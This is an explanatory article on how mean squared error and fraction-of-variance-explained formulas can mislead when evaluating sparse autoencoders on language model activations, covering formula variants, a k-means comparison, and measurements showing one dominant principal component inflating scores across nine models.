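# What mean squared error and fraction of variance explained miss in sparse autoencoder reconstruction

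## Activations, sparse autoencoders and squared error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, which are the long lists of numbers the larger network computes on the way to its output. The SAE approximates each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside, then examine individual directions, label them and test how they affect the output. They usually measure the error of the approximation either as the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and approximated numbers, or as the fraction of variance explained, which compares that error with how much the original numbers vary.

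### The vectors inside a language model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, called the activation and written x, with d coordinates. An attention part of the layer moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Small models have hundreds of coordinates and large ones can have tens of thousands, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

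Elhage and colleagues also gave the account of these vectors that most work on SAEs assumes. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The activation after any layer, called the residual stream, is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of every layer so far. Later layers receive only this sum, not the separate terms. In this account, no coordinate is special, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weights to match, and get the same behaviour. Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may be at any angle to the coordinate axes. In trained models, however, a few coordinates do stand out because they hold massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest.

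Layers do not take in the residual stream as it stands. Modern models apply layer normalization just before each attention part and each MLP, and this step rescales every token's vector to a standard size. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that use a simple version, RMSNorm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula: divide x by the root mean square of its coordinates,

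RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d),

then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both come out as (0.85, 1.13) before the weights apply. The older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's own coordinates, so it discards a uniform shift as well as the scale, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows. Either way the layer gets the vector's direction and not its length. Length still counts in the residual stream itself, since adding a given output to a long vector turns it less than adding the same output to a short one.

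### What a sparse autoencoder computes

SAEs rest on two hypotheses that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes as useful but unproven. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that a model encodes more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If both are right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and it may be possible to learn that set from examples.

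An SAE has an encoder, which decides which directions to use and how strongly, and a decoder, which adds them up. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use a design named TopK after its sparsity rule:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation and multiplies the result by a learned matrix E, which yields m numbers. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number zᵢ by its own learned direction fᵢ, a vector with d coordinates. It then sums the products and adds b back to get the reconstruction, x̂. A direction together with its value zᵢ is called a latent, though many papers call it a "feature".

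The number of latents, m, is normally much larger than d. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs with m = 4d and k = 64. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so an SAE for GPT-2 has 3,072 latents, 64 of which are in use on any one token. Gao and colleagues trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4.

Training adjusts E, b and the directions to make one quantity small, the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

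‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²

The loss for a TopK SAE is just the squared error, apart from an auxiliary term that Gao and colleagues add to stop latents from becoming permanently inactive. The reconstruction score of such an SAE therefore measures the same quantity that its training minimized. Earlier SAEs had no fixed k. Their loss added a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values, which pushes many of them to zero but also makes the rest too small. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect shrinkage. Part of the error in these earlier SAEs comes from the penalty and would remain even if the directions were right.

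The MSE is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. Some code also divides by d, so two published values can differ by a factor of several hundred for this reason alone.

### Variance and error along perpendicular directions

The size of an error means little unless we know how much the activations vary. For example, suppose four tokens have the activations (14, 8), (12, 10), (6, 4) and (8, 2). Their mean is (10, 6), and their deviations from it are (4, 2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) and (−2, −4).

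The variance of a coordinate is the average of its squared deviations. For the first coordinate, it is (16 + 4 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 10, and for the second it is also 10. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, which is 8 here. It is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The total variance is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, which is 20 here.

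Variance also has a value along any slanted direction. To find it, take a vector u of length one, project each deviation onto u, and average the squares of the projections. If u = (p, q), this gives

variance along u = 10p² + 10q² + 2 × 8pq.

The result reaches its maximum of 18 when p and q both equal 0.707, halfway between the axes. That direction, along which the data vary most, is the first principal component, or PC1. In two dimensions, the only line perpendicular to PC1 runs along (0.707, −0.707), and the variance along it is 2, so PC1 holds 90% of the total variance. With d coordinates, there are d components. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to PC1, the third is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first two, and so on.

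The original axes split the total as 10 + 10 and the principal components split it as 18 + 2. Both sums are 20, and any other pair of perpendicular directions would give 20 too. The reason is Pythagoras' theorem. If u₁, …, u_d are perpendicular vectors of length one, then for every vector v

‖v‖² = (u₁·v)² + (u₂·v)² + … + (u_d·v)²,

where u₁·v is the projection of v onto u₁. Put the deviation of an activation from the mean in place of v, average over tokens, and the left side becomes the total variance while the right side becomes the sum of the variances along the d directions. Turning the axes moves variance from one term to another and leaves the total alone.

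The vector v in the theorem can also be the error x − x̂. Averaging over tokens then shows that MSE is the sum of the mean squared errors along any d perpendicular directions. Suppose that an SAE with the offset b = (10, 6) reconstructs the activation (14, 8) from a single latent that points along PC1 and has the value 1.41. The reconstruction is (11, 7) and the error is (3, 1). The squared error is 9 + 1 along the original axes and 8 + 2 along the principal components, so the total is 10 in both cases. One unit of squared error adds the same amount to the MSE in any direction, regardless of how much the activations vary in that direction.

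The directions have to be perpendicular for their variances to add up to the total. The variance along (1, 0) is 10 and the variance along PC1 is 18, and these add up to more than the total variance because the two directions overlap. Some of an SAE's latents must also overlap, because a space with d coordinates has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions and the SAE has more latents than that. So one cannot divide the variance, or the error, among the latents by measuring it along each one and adding the results.

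### Why researchers measure reconstruction

An SAE is useful to the extent that people can study its latents in place of the raw activation. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error vector, x = x̂ + e. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is in e, so people who look only at the latents miss it. Researchers often keep e in the calculation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the subnetworks behind particular model behaviours, inserts SAEs into a running model and adds the error back so that the model's computation is unchanged. But e is a dense vector with no labels, and adding it back doesn't explain what it represents.

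*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how reconstruction error can hide part of a model's mechanism. The researchers used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct the output of the MLPs from the residual stream, and drew graphs of how latents influence one another as a model answers a prompt. In these graphs, reconstruction error appears as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The researchers could still find a mechanism in many graphs. But when the prompt was a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused the request, and the researchers could not trace the inputs to the latents behind the refusal.

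Reconstruction error is hard to interpret without L0, the mean number of latents active per token, which is k in a TopK SAE. For a given set of directions, the best reconstruction from 65 latents is at least as close as the best from 64, because the extra latent can take the value zero. With free choice of values, d independent directions can reconstruct any d-dimensional vector exactly, whether or not the directions mean anything. For this reason, Gao and colleagues restrict their formula for how error falls with k to values of k far below d.

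Papers therefore tend to report a curve of error against L0 rather than a single score. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, trains SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plots reconstruction fidelity at each level. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to argue for a new encoder, reporting that it needs about half as many active latents to reach comparable fidelity.

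Even L0 is not enough to compare SAEs, because the total number of latents also matters. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token but reveal no structure. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, calls the curve of fidelity against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating them.

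### The inference from a high score

At an ordinary L0, the scores can look excellent. Delisle and Tan report that SAEs explain 99.6% of the variance of GPT-2's activations, and remark that on such metrics SAEs "appear to succeed". Going from a high score to the natural conclusion that little that matters was lost requires a two-step inference.

The score is a single number, an average over tokens of a sum over directions. One step is to infer from a good score that the reconstruction is close to the activation on most tokens and in most of the directions along which activations differ. The other step is to assume that if x̂ is close to x, the layers that follow would compute nearly the same thing from either, so a small error is also unimportant.

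A reconstruction might be poor in many directions that the later layers hardly use, leaving the model's behaviour almost unchanged. It might also be close everywhere but miss something small on which the output depends. Gao and colleagues warn of this second possibility, saying that an SAE with any remaining error may fail to capture the features most relevant to behaviour. They measure both the squared error and the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

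## Formulas for the fraction of variance explained

Researchers normalize the MSE by dividing it by a measure of how much the activations vary. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and one minus the FVU is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which many papers call "explained variance" or R². Papers and software libraries do the division in several ways, so the same SAE on the same text can explain 99% of the variance by one formula and 75% by another.

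### Four formulas

Let μ be the mean activation over N tokens. For token t with activation x and reconstruction x̂, let err(t) = ‖x − x̂‖² be the squared error of the reconstruction and dist(t) = ‖x − μ‖² be the squared distance from the mean.

(a) The pooled formula adds up the errors, adds up the distances, and divides once:

FVU = (err(1) + … + err(N)) / (dist(1) + … + dist(N))

This is the MSE divided by the total variance. It compares the SAE with a baseline that predicts μ for every token. An FVU of 100% means that the SAE does no better than this baseline. If the FVU exceeds 100%, the FVE is negative. FVU without a qualifier refers to the pooled formula.

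(b) The per-token formula divides first and averages afterwards:

per-token FVU = (err(1)/dist(1) + … + err(N)/dist(N)) / N

(c) The per-coordinate formula computes a separate FVU for each of the d coordinates, using only the errors and deviations in that coordinate, then averages the d results.

(d) The uncentered formula is the pooled formula without the mean subtracted in the denominator:

uncentered FVU = (err(1) + … + err(N)) / (‖x‖² summed over the N tokens)

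### Averaging over tokens

The pooled FVU is also an average of the ratios err(t)/dist(t), but it weights each token by dist(t). A token 50 times as far from the mean as another gets 2,500 times the weight. The per-token formula weights all tokens equally.

Suppose that 99 of 100 tokens each have a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 25. The remaining token has a squared distance of 250,000 and a squared error of 250. The errors add up to 2,725 and the distances to 259,900, so the pooled FVU is about 1.0%. The per-token ratios are 0.25 for the 99 ordinary tokens and 0.001 for the outlier, and their average is about 24.8%. The FVE is therefore about 99% with the pooled formula and about 75% with the per-token average.

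The outlier holds 96% of the total variance, so the pooled score mostly measures how well the SAE reconstructs that one token. If the SAE had output μ for each of the 99 ordinary tokens, capturing nothing specific to them, the pooled FVU would have risen only to 3.9%, while the per-token FVU would have been 99%. Real language models also produce activations this far from the rest on a few tokens.

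The per-token formula has the opposite weakness, because a token very close to the mean can have an enormous ratio. If the outlier is replaced by a token with a squared distance of 0.01 from the mean and the same squared error as the others, 25, the new token's ratio is 2,500. The per-token FVU then rises to about 2,500%, while the pooled FVU is 25%. If a token lies exactly at the mean, the per-token formula divides by zero. Tokens very close to the mean should be rare when d is in the hundreds, since an activation has to be near the mean in every coordinate, but one is enough to distort the average.

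A short identity gives the exact gap between the two scores. Let r(t) = err(t)/dist(t). Then

pooled FVU = per-token FVU + Cov(dist, r) / mean(dist),

where Cov(dist, r) is the covariance of the distance and the ratio across tokens. The scores are equal if the SAE's relative error has no linear relation to distance from the mean. If the SAE does relatively better on distant tokens, as in the first example, the covariance is negative and the pooled FVU is lower.

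### Averaging over coordinates

The pooled formula weights coordinates by their variance, just as it weights tokens by their distance, while the per-coordinate formula weights all coordinates equally. A coordinate with massive activations can dominate the pooled score, but it is only one of d terms in the per-coordinate average. A coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as any other in that average, and a tiny error in it can produce a huge ratio of error to variance.

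The per-coordinate formula also depends on the choice of axes. Take again the four activations (14, 8), (12, 10), (6, 4) and (8, 2), which have a variance of 10 in each coordinate, 18 along PC1 and 2 along the perpendicular direction. Suppose an SAE recovers the position along PC1 exactly but none of the variation along the perpendicular direction. It reconstructs the first two activations as (13, 9) and the last two as (7, 3), so every error is 1 or −1 in each coordinate.

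In the original coordinates, the FVU is 1/10 along each axis, so the average is 10%. If we rotate the axes to the principal components, the FVU is 0/18 along one axis and 2/2 along the other, so the average is 50%, even though the reconstructions are the same. The pooled FVU is 2/20, or 10%, before and after the rotation, because rotating the axes doesn't change the total error or the total variance. This matters for the residual stream, where most interpretability work assumes that the coordinate axes have no special meaning.

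### Subtracting the mean

The mean squared norm of a set of activations splits into two parts:

mean of ‖x‖² = total variance + ‖μ‖²

The uncentered formula therefore has a denominator that is too large by ‖μ‖², and

uncentered FVU = FVU × variance / (variance + ‖μ‖²).

For example, suppose that the mean has a squared norm of 900, the variance is 100 and the MSE is 25. The FVU is 25/100, or 25%. The uncentered FVU is 25/(900 + 100), or 2.5%. The FVE is therefore 75% if the mean is subtracted and 97.5% if it isn't.

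The uncentered formula compares the SAE with a baseline that predicts zero for every token, which is easy to beat. An SAE with no active latents still outputs its offset b. If b equals μ, the error is 100 and the uncentered FVU is 10%, so the SAE scores 90% variance explained even though its output is the same for every token. The same SAE scores 0% when the mean is subtracted. The two formulas agree only when the mean is zero, and they differ more as the mean grows relative to the spread.

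Another error is to subtract the average of each activation's own coordinates instead of the dataset mean. The activations (1, −1) and (3, −3) each have coordinates that average to zero, so this subtraction leaves them unchanged, and their mean is still (2, −2). Code that then divides by the squared norm is still using the uncentered formula. Gao and colleagues also subtract the coordinate average, then scale each activation to length one, but they divide the MSE by the error of always predicting the mean activation, which is the pooled formula.

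Evaluation code usually processes text in batches, and some code measures variance around each batch's mean instead of the dataset mean. With batches of equal size, the total variance is the average variance within batches plus the variance of the batch means around the dataset mean. If the total variance is 100 and the batch means account for 20 of it, an MSE of 25 gives an FVU of 25% with the dataset mean and 31% with the batch means. The gap tends to be larger when batches are small or come from only a few documents, since tokens from one document share a language and a subject. In a batch of one token, the mean is the token's own activation, so the variance is zero.

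Averaging the scores of separate batches also makes the result depend on batch size, which people normally choose to fit the computer's memory. This happens even if μ is the same throughout. If the 100 tokens from the outlier example are split into ten batches of ten, nine batches have an FVU of 25% and the batch with the outlier has an FVU of 0.2%. The average of the ten scores is 22.5%, although the pooled FVU of the same tokens is 1.0%. Batches of one token would reproduce the per-token formula, and a single batch of 100 would reproduce the pooled formula.

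Code can avoid both problems by keeping running totals of the activations, their squared norms and the squared errors. At the end, the mean activation is μ, the mean squared norm minus ‖μ‖² is the variance, and the mean squared error divided by that variance is the pooled FVU.

### The k-means comparison

In early 2025, interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim ran an experiment in which the choice of FVE formula changed the conclusion. He wanted to know whether the high FVE of SAEs is evidence that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, or whether activations might just fall into clusters that SAEs exploit. He compared SAEs with k-means clustering, which divides activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the center of its group. K-means uses one center per token rather than a sum of directions, so it resembles an SAE with an L0 of 1.

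Heimersheim used layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 coordinates. He fitted 4,096 and 16,384 clusters, matching the number of latents in the SAEs he compared them with. His first write-up reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents per token matched it. That would have been a poor result for SAEs, because clustering uses only one cluster center per token.

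Another researcher tried to reproduce the clustering result and got an FVE of only 60%, or 72% with Heimersheim's code for the score. The discussion that followed uncovered two errors. Heimersheim had not subtracted the mean in the denominator, but this made only a small difference of 3 to 8%. The larger error was that he had scored the clusters with one formula and copied the SAEs' scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE results, which had used a different one, the per-token formula.

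Heimersheim then applied the pooled formula to everything. K-means now explained 72 to 87% of the variance, comparable to the basic SAE design but below better SAEs, which often exceeded 90%. He concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs. The researcher who had tried to reproduce the original result found a similar gap on GPT-2, where 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%.

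The corrected numbers are still a useful baseline. By this measure, an SAE that explains 85% of the variance in these layers does no better than a method that represents each token by a single point from a list. The later version of Heimersheim's code avoids the original mistake by computing both the pooled and per-token scores on the same 100,000 tokens, with the mean taken over all of them.

### Whether the per-token formula is a mistake

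After the correction, Heimersheim posted a public notice, *PSA*, warning that people define explained variance differently. He called the pooled formula the sensible one. Neither he nor a colleague could think of a natural quantity that the per-token formula corresponds to, though he described it as something like an average of relative improvements, with more weight on samples close to the mean.

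One commenter argued that the per-token formula had to be a bug, because it does not yield a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be zero or close to it. Heimersheim had the impression that people working with SAEs saw the two formulas as alternative definitions to choose between. He also had a practical reason not to worry much about the difference, because when he scored a range of SAEs both ways, the two FVUs were approximately proportional within each layer. This suggests that either formula, used consistently, would rank the SAEs within a layer in much the same order. However, the ratio between the two scores differed between layers 3 and 4, so the choice of formula could change a comparison across layers.

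We should expect proportional scores if the SAEs of a layer all have trouble with the same tokens. If one SAE has half the squared error of another on every token, both its pooled and its per-token FVU are half as large, whatever the distribution of distances. The scores can fail to be proportional when SAEs differ in which tokens they reconstruct well. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with one outlier, a second SAE might have a squared error of 20 on each ordinary token and 2,500 on the outlier. Its pooled FVU would be 1.7%, worse than the first SAE's 1.0%, but its per-token FVU would be 19.8%, better than the first SAE's 24.8%. A change in SAE design that mainly affects distant tokens could produce a reversal like this, and Heimersheim's test on two layers of one small model can't rule it out.

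The commenter was right that the per-token score is not a fraction of variance, and software that labels it "explained variance" makes Heimersheim's mistake more likely. But the calculation can still be useful. With one outlier among 100 tokens, an average relative error of 24.8% describes the 99 ordinary tokens much better than a pooled FVU of 1.0%. The per-token score needs a different name and some protection against denominators near zero.

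### What libraries and papers compute

The formula in SAEBench affects many published results because researchers use the suite widely. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. According to *PSA*, both SAEBench and SAELens, a library for training and analyzing SAEs, used the per-token formula in early 2025. The code summed over the coordinates of each token in the numerator and the denominator, divided, and then averaged over tokens. The separate sums were easy to misread, and one commenter took the formula to be pooled.

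Heimersheim wrote that he was in touch with the SAEBench developers about replacing the formula or offering both versions, and that SAELens would probably need the same change. The projects' introductory documentation doesn't say which formula they use. *SAEBench* describes explained variance only as a measure of how much of the data's variability the model captures, and SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* just lists it among the metrics logged during training. Comparing an old score with a new one therefore requires checking the evaluation code in the version that produced each score.

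Some authors define the fraction of variance explained. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post that compares reconstruction scores with the effect of reconstructions on a model's predictions, gives the pooled formula with the mean subtracted. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, a report on a public set of SAEs, describes the MSE normalized by the overall variance, which also suggests the pooled formula.

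General-purpose libraries add another variant. TorchMetrics' *Explained Variance* computes

1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

for each coordinate and by default averages the results with equal weights. This is the per-coordinate formula with one difference. The numerator is the variance of the error and not its mean square, so any error that is the same on every token drops out. Suppose an SAE reconstructed the four activations (14, 8), (12, 10), (6, 4) and (8, 2) perfectly except for adding (3, 4) to each. The error would never vary, and the library would report an explained variance of 100%. The squared error on each token would be 25, more than the total variance of 20, so the pooled FVU would be 125%.

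A coordinate that never varies makes the denominator zero. By default, scikit-learn's *explained_variance_score* replaces the undefined result with 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are not. The replacement applies only to constant coordinates, so a coordinate that barely varies can still have a large negative score and pull down the average.

An earlier edition of TorchMetrics' *Explained Variance* lists an option to weight the coordinates by their variance. The weights cancel the variances in the individual denominators, leaving the summed variance of the errors divided by the total variance. This ratio no longer depends on the choice of axes, and it matches the pooled formula whenever the average error is zero.

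## How one high-variance direction can set the score

The pooled FVU is the average of the coordinates' individual FVUs, weighted by their variance. This holds for any set of perpendicular directions. In the middle layers of many language models, one direction holds more than 90% of the variance, so it gets more than 90% of the weight. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well can have an excellent score while missing a third of the variance in the other directions.

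### FVU as an average over directions

Let u₁, …, u_d be perpendicular vectors of length one. Write Vᵢ for the variance of the activations along uᵢ, and Eᵢ for the mean squared error along uᵢ, which is the average of (uᵢ·(x − x̂))² over tokens. The directional FVU is the ratio of the two:

directional FVU along uᵢ = Eᵢ / Vᵢ

By Pythagoras' theorem, the errors E₁, …, E_d add up to the MSE, and the variances V₁, …, V_d add up to the total variance V. The pooled FVU is therefore

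FVU = (E₁ + … + E_d) / V = (V₁/V) × (E₁/V₁) + … + (V_d/V) × (E_d/V_d).

This is an average of the directional FVUs, weighted by each direction's share of the total variance. Principal components make the weights as unequal as possible, because no direction has more variance than PC1.

For the four activations (14, 8), (12, 10), (6, 4) and (8, 2), PC1 accounts for 90% of the variance and the perpendicular direction for 10%. An SAE that recovers only PC1 therefore has an FVU of 10%. One that recovers only the perpendicular direction has an FVU of 90%, although each SAE misses one direction completely.

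### Separating PC1 from the rest

The weighted average can also have just two terms, one for PC1 and one for all the other directions together. Delisle and Tan call the second term's ratio the content FVU. To compute it, they project PC1 out of both the error and the activation's deviation from the mean, then divide the remaining squared error by the remaining variance. "Content" here means everything outside PC1, whether or not it is meaningful. With w1 for PC1's share of the total variance,

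total FVU = w1 × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w1) × (content FVU).

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term is close to zero, and

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w1).

Suppose w1 is 0.97. An SAE that reproduces PC1 exactly and captures nothing else has a total FVU of 3%, so it explains 97% of the variance. The whole range from capturing none of the content to all of it falls between 97% and 100%. At 99% of variance explained, the content FVU is 1%/0.03, or 33%. At 99.5% it is 17%, and at 99.9% it is still 3.3%.

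Dividing the total FVU by 1 − w1 gives an upper limit on the content FVU, because some of the error may lie along PC1. When w1 is 0.97, a total FVU of 1% gives a limit of 33%. If half of the error were along PC1, the content FVU would be 17%. But training on squared error favors accuracy along PC1, since failing to explain 1% of the variance there adds as much to the loss as failing to explain 32% of the content variance.

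### Measurements on nine language models

Delisle and Tan measured both scores on GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token on residual stream activations from the middle layer of each model. The training text was five million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with each passage cut off at 128 tokens. They scored the SAEs on 200,000 tokens of separate test text and averaged the results over three or five training runs for each model.

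| Model | PC1 share (w1) | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 890 |
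| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave a third of the content variance unexplained.

Error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error in every model, so the approximation is very close. For GPT-2, 1 − w1 is 0.0315, and dividing 0.443% by 0.0315 gives 14.1%, the same as the measured content FVU. These figures also imply that the SAEs explain more than 99.97% of the variance along PC1 in every model.

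The models rank differently on total FVU and content FVU. Qwen has the lowest total FVU of the nine but the highest content FVU. Gemma-2-9B's total FVU is the highest, 180 times Qwen's, even though its content FVU is lower. Across the nine models, content FVU varies by only a factor of three. Most of the difference in total FVU therefore comes from how much variance lies along PC1, which is a property of the model's activations and not of the SAE.

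An experiment on DINOv2, an image model, shows the same effect within one model. PC1 originally held 96.2% of the variance of its activations. Delisle and Tan gave the model an extra token, called a register, and redirected the output of 50 neurons that produce unusually large activations to it, which reduced PC1's share to 4.0%. Total FVU rose from 1.3% for SAEs trained on the original activations to 41.5% for SAEs trained on the new ones, while content FVU rose only from 34.3% to 42.9%.

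Content FVU is a variance-weighted average over many directions, so a second dominant direction could also distort it. This does not happen in the middle layer of Pythia-160M, where PC1 holds 92.4% of the variance and the second principal component holds 0.7%. The second component has about 9% of the variance outside PC1, so no single direction has most of the weight in the content FVU.

### Comparison with principal components

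To test whether a content FVU of 33% means that the SAE learned little besides PC1, Delisle and Tan compared the SAEs with two simpler methods, each of which describes a token's content with 64 numbers. Fixed PCA uses the 64 principal components after PC1 for every token. No other fixed set of 64 directions would give a lower average squared error on the data used to find the components. For each token, adaptive PCA picks the 64 components along which that token has the largest values.

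Depending on the model, fixed PCA left 34 to 74% of the content variance unexplained, adaptive PCA left 21 to 64%, and the SAEs left 12 to 32%. On GPT-2, fixed PCA left 54%, adaptive PCA 36% and the SAE 14%. The SAE's advantage over adaptive PCA was smallest on Qwen, where the SAE left 32% and adaptive PCA left 47%.

The comparison favors PCA in that the SAE has to reconstruct both PC1 and the content with the same 64 latents. But the SAE selects those latents from 4d directions, while adaptive PCA selects from fewer than d, so the results don't separate the benefit of better directions from the benefit of having more of them. They do show that the SAEs capture a lot of structure outside PC1 that principal components miss.

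This difference would be hard to see in total FVU. A method that reproduced PC1 exactly and used fixed PCA for the rest would explain about 98.3% of GPT-2's variance, compared with 99.6% for the SAE. On Qwen it would explain 99.93%, compared with 99.96%.

### Training without PC1

One way to remove PC1's influence is to train the SAE on activations that don't contain it. Delisle and Tan call their version of this PC1 bypass. For each activation, they subtract the mean μ and then the component along PC1, and train the SAE to reconstruct what remains. To get a complete reconstruction, they add both parts back, taking the PC1 component directly from the original activation:

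x̂ = μ + (v·(x − μ)) v + r̂,

where v is the vector of length one along PC1 and r̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the remainder.

For example, the activation (14, 8) deviates from the mean (10, 6) by (4, 2). Its deviation has a component of (3, 3) along PC1, which leaves a remainder of (1, −1). If the SAE reconstructs the remainder as (0.8, −0.8), the full reconstruction is (10, 6) + (3, 3) + (0.8, −0.8), or (13.8, 8.2). All of the error is in the remainder, which is the part the SAE had to learn.

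Bypass lowered content FVU in all nine models, but the improvement was large only in Qwen, where content FVU fell by about a third, from 33.0% to 21.8%. Llama's fell from 25.5% to 24.3%. In the other seven models, the relative reduction was between 0.8% and 2.2%. Having to reconstruct PC1 is therefore not the main reason most standard SAEs score poorly on content. With PC1 bypassed, the SAEs still leave 11 to 28% of the content variance unexplained.

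Bypass has a small advantage in these results because it uses 65 numbers per token, 64 latents plus the PC1 value, while the standard SAE uses 64. Delisle and Tan repeated the experiment on four models with 63 latents plus the PC1 value, so that the totals matched. Bypass kept 99.4% of its improvement on Qwen, 75% on GPT-2, 80% on Pythia-1.4B and 68% on Gemma-2-2B. The extra number therefore accounted for almost none of the improvement on Qwen and a fifth to a third of it on the other three models.

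The rest of the improvement probably comes from latents that no longer have to help reconstruct PC1. In principle, PC1 needs only two latents, pointing in opposite directions because latents in these SAEs can't take negative values. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that many of the most frequently active latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs form opposed pairs, and that some frequently active latents reconstruct PC1.

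Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs used far more latents for PC1. They counted a latent as partly aligned with PC1 if its squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, compared with an average of about 0.0013 for a random direction in GPT-2's activation space. On tokens with unusually large activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were partly aligned in each of the three models (GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen). The training loss doesn't discourage this, because several partly aligned latents can add up to PC1 while their other components cancel. The latents that do this vary from one training run to the next.

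On ordinary tokens, the count was about 3 in GPT-2, 1 in Pythia-1.4B and 27 in Qwen. Qwen's standard SAEs so had far fewer latents free for the content of ordinary text, which may partly explain why bypass helped them most. Even so, two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activations. On the other 98.1%, the squared error outside PC1 fell by 15%, less than half the overall reduction. Bypass removes PC1 from the average over directions, but a few tokens can still have a large effect on the content FVU.

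Researchers can also change the weights by rescaling or filtering the activations before training. Public SAEs trained this way often have nearly equal total and content FVUs.

### What happens when PC1 is deleted

One objection to content FVU is that the language model may depend on PC1, in which case an SAE deserves credit for reconstructing it. Delisle and Tan tested this by editing the middle-layer activations of eight of the models and running the later layers as usual. They measured the effect on cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

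One edit deletes PC1 by setting every activation's value along it to the overall mean. A milder edit sets each value to the mean for its token position, so all first tokens share one value and all second tokens share another, whatever the words are.

| Model | Original loss | PC1 deleted | PC1 set to its mean at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 |
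| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 |

Deleting PC1 harmed every model. Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 350. Deleting a random direction changed the loss by at most about 0.01 in any model. The objection is therefore right that the models depend on PC1.

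However, four of the eight models (GPT-2, Llama and both Gemma models) need very little information from PC1. Setting it to its mean value at each position restored the loss almost completely, so PC1 works much like a signal that is the same for every text. A short table of these means could supply the same signal that an SAE reproduces.

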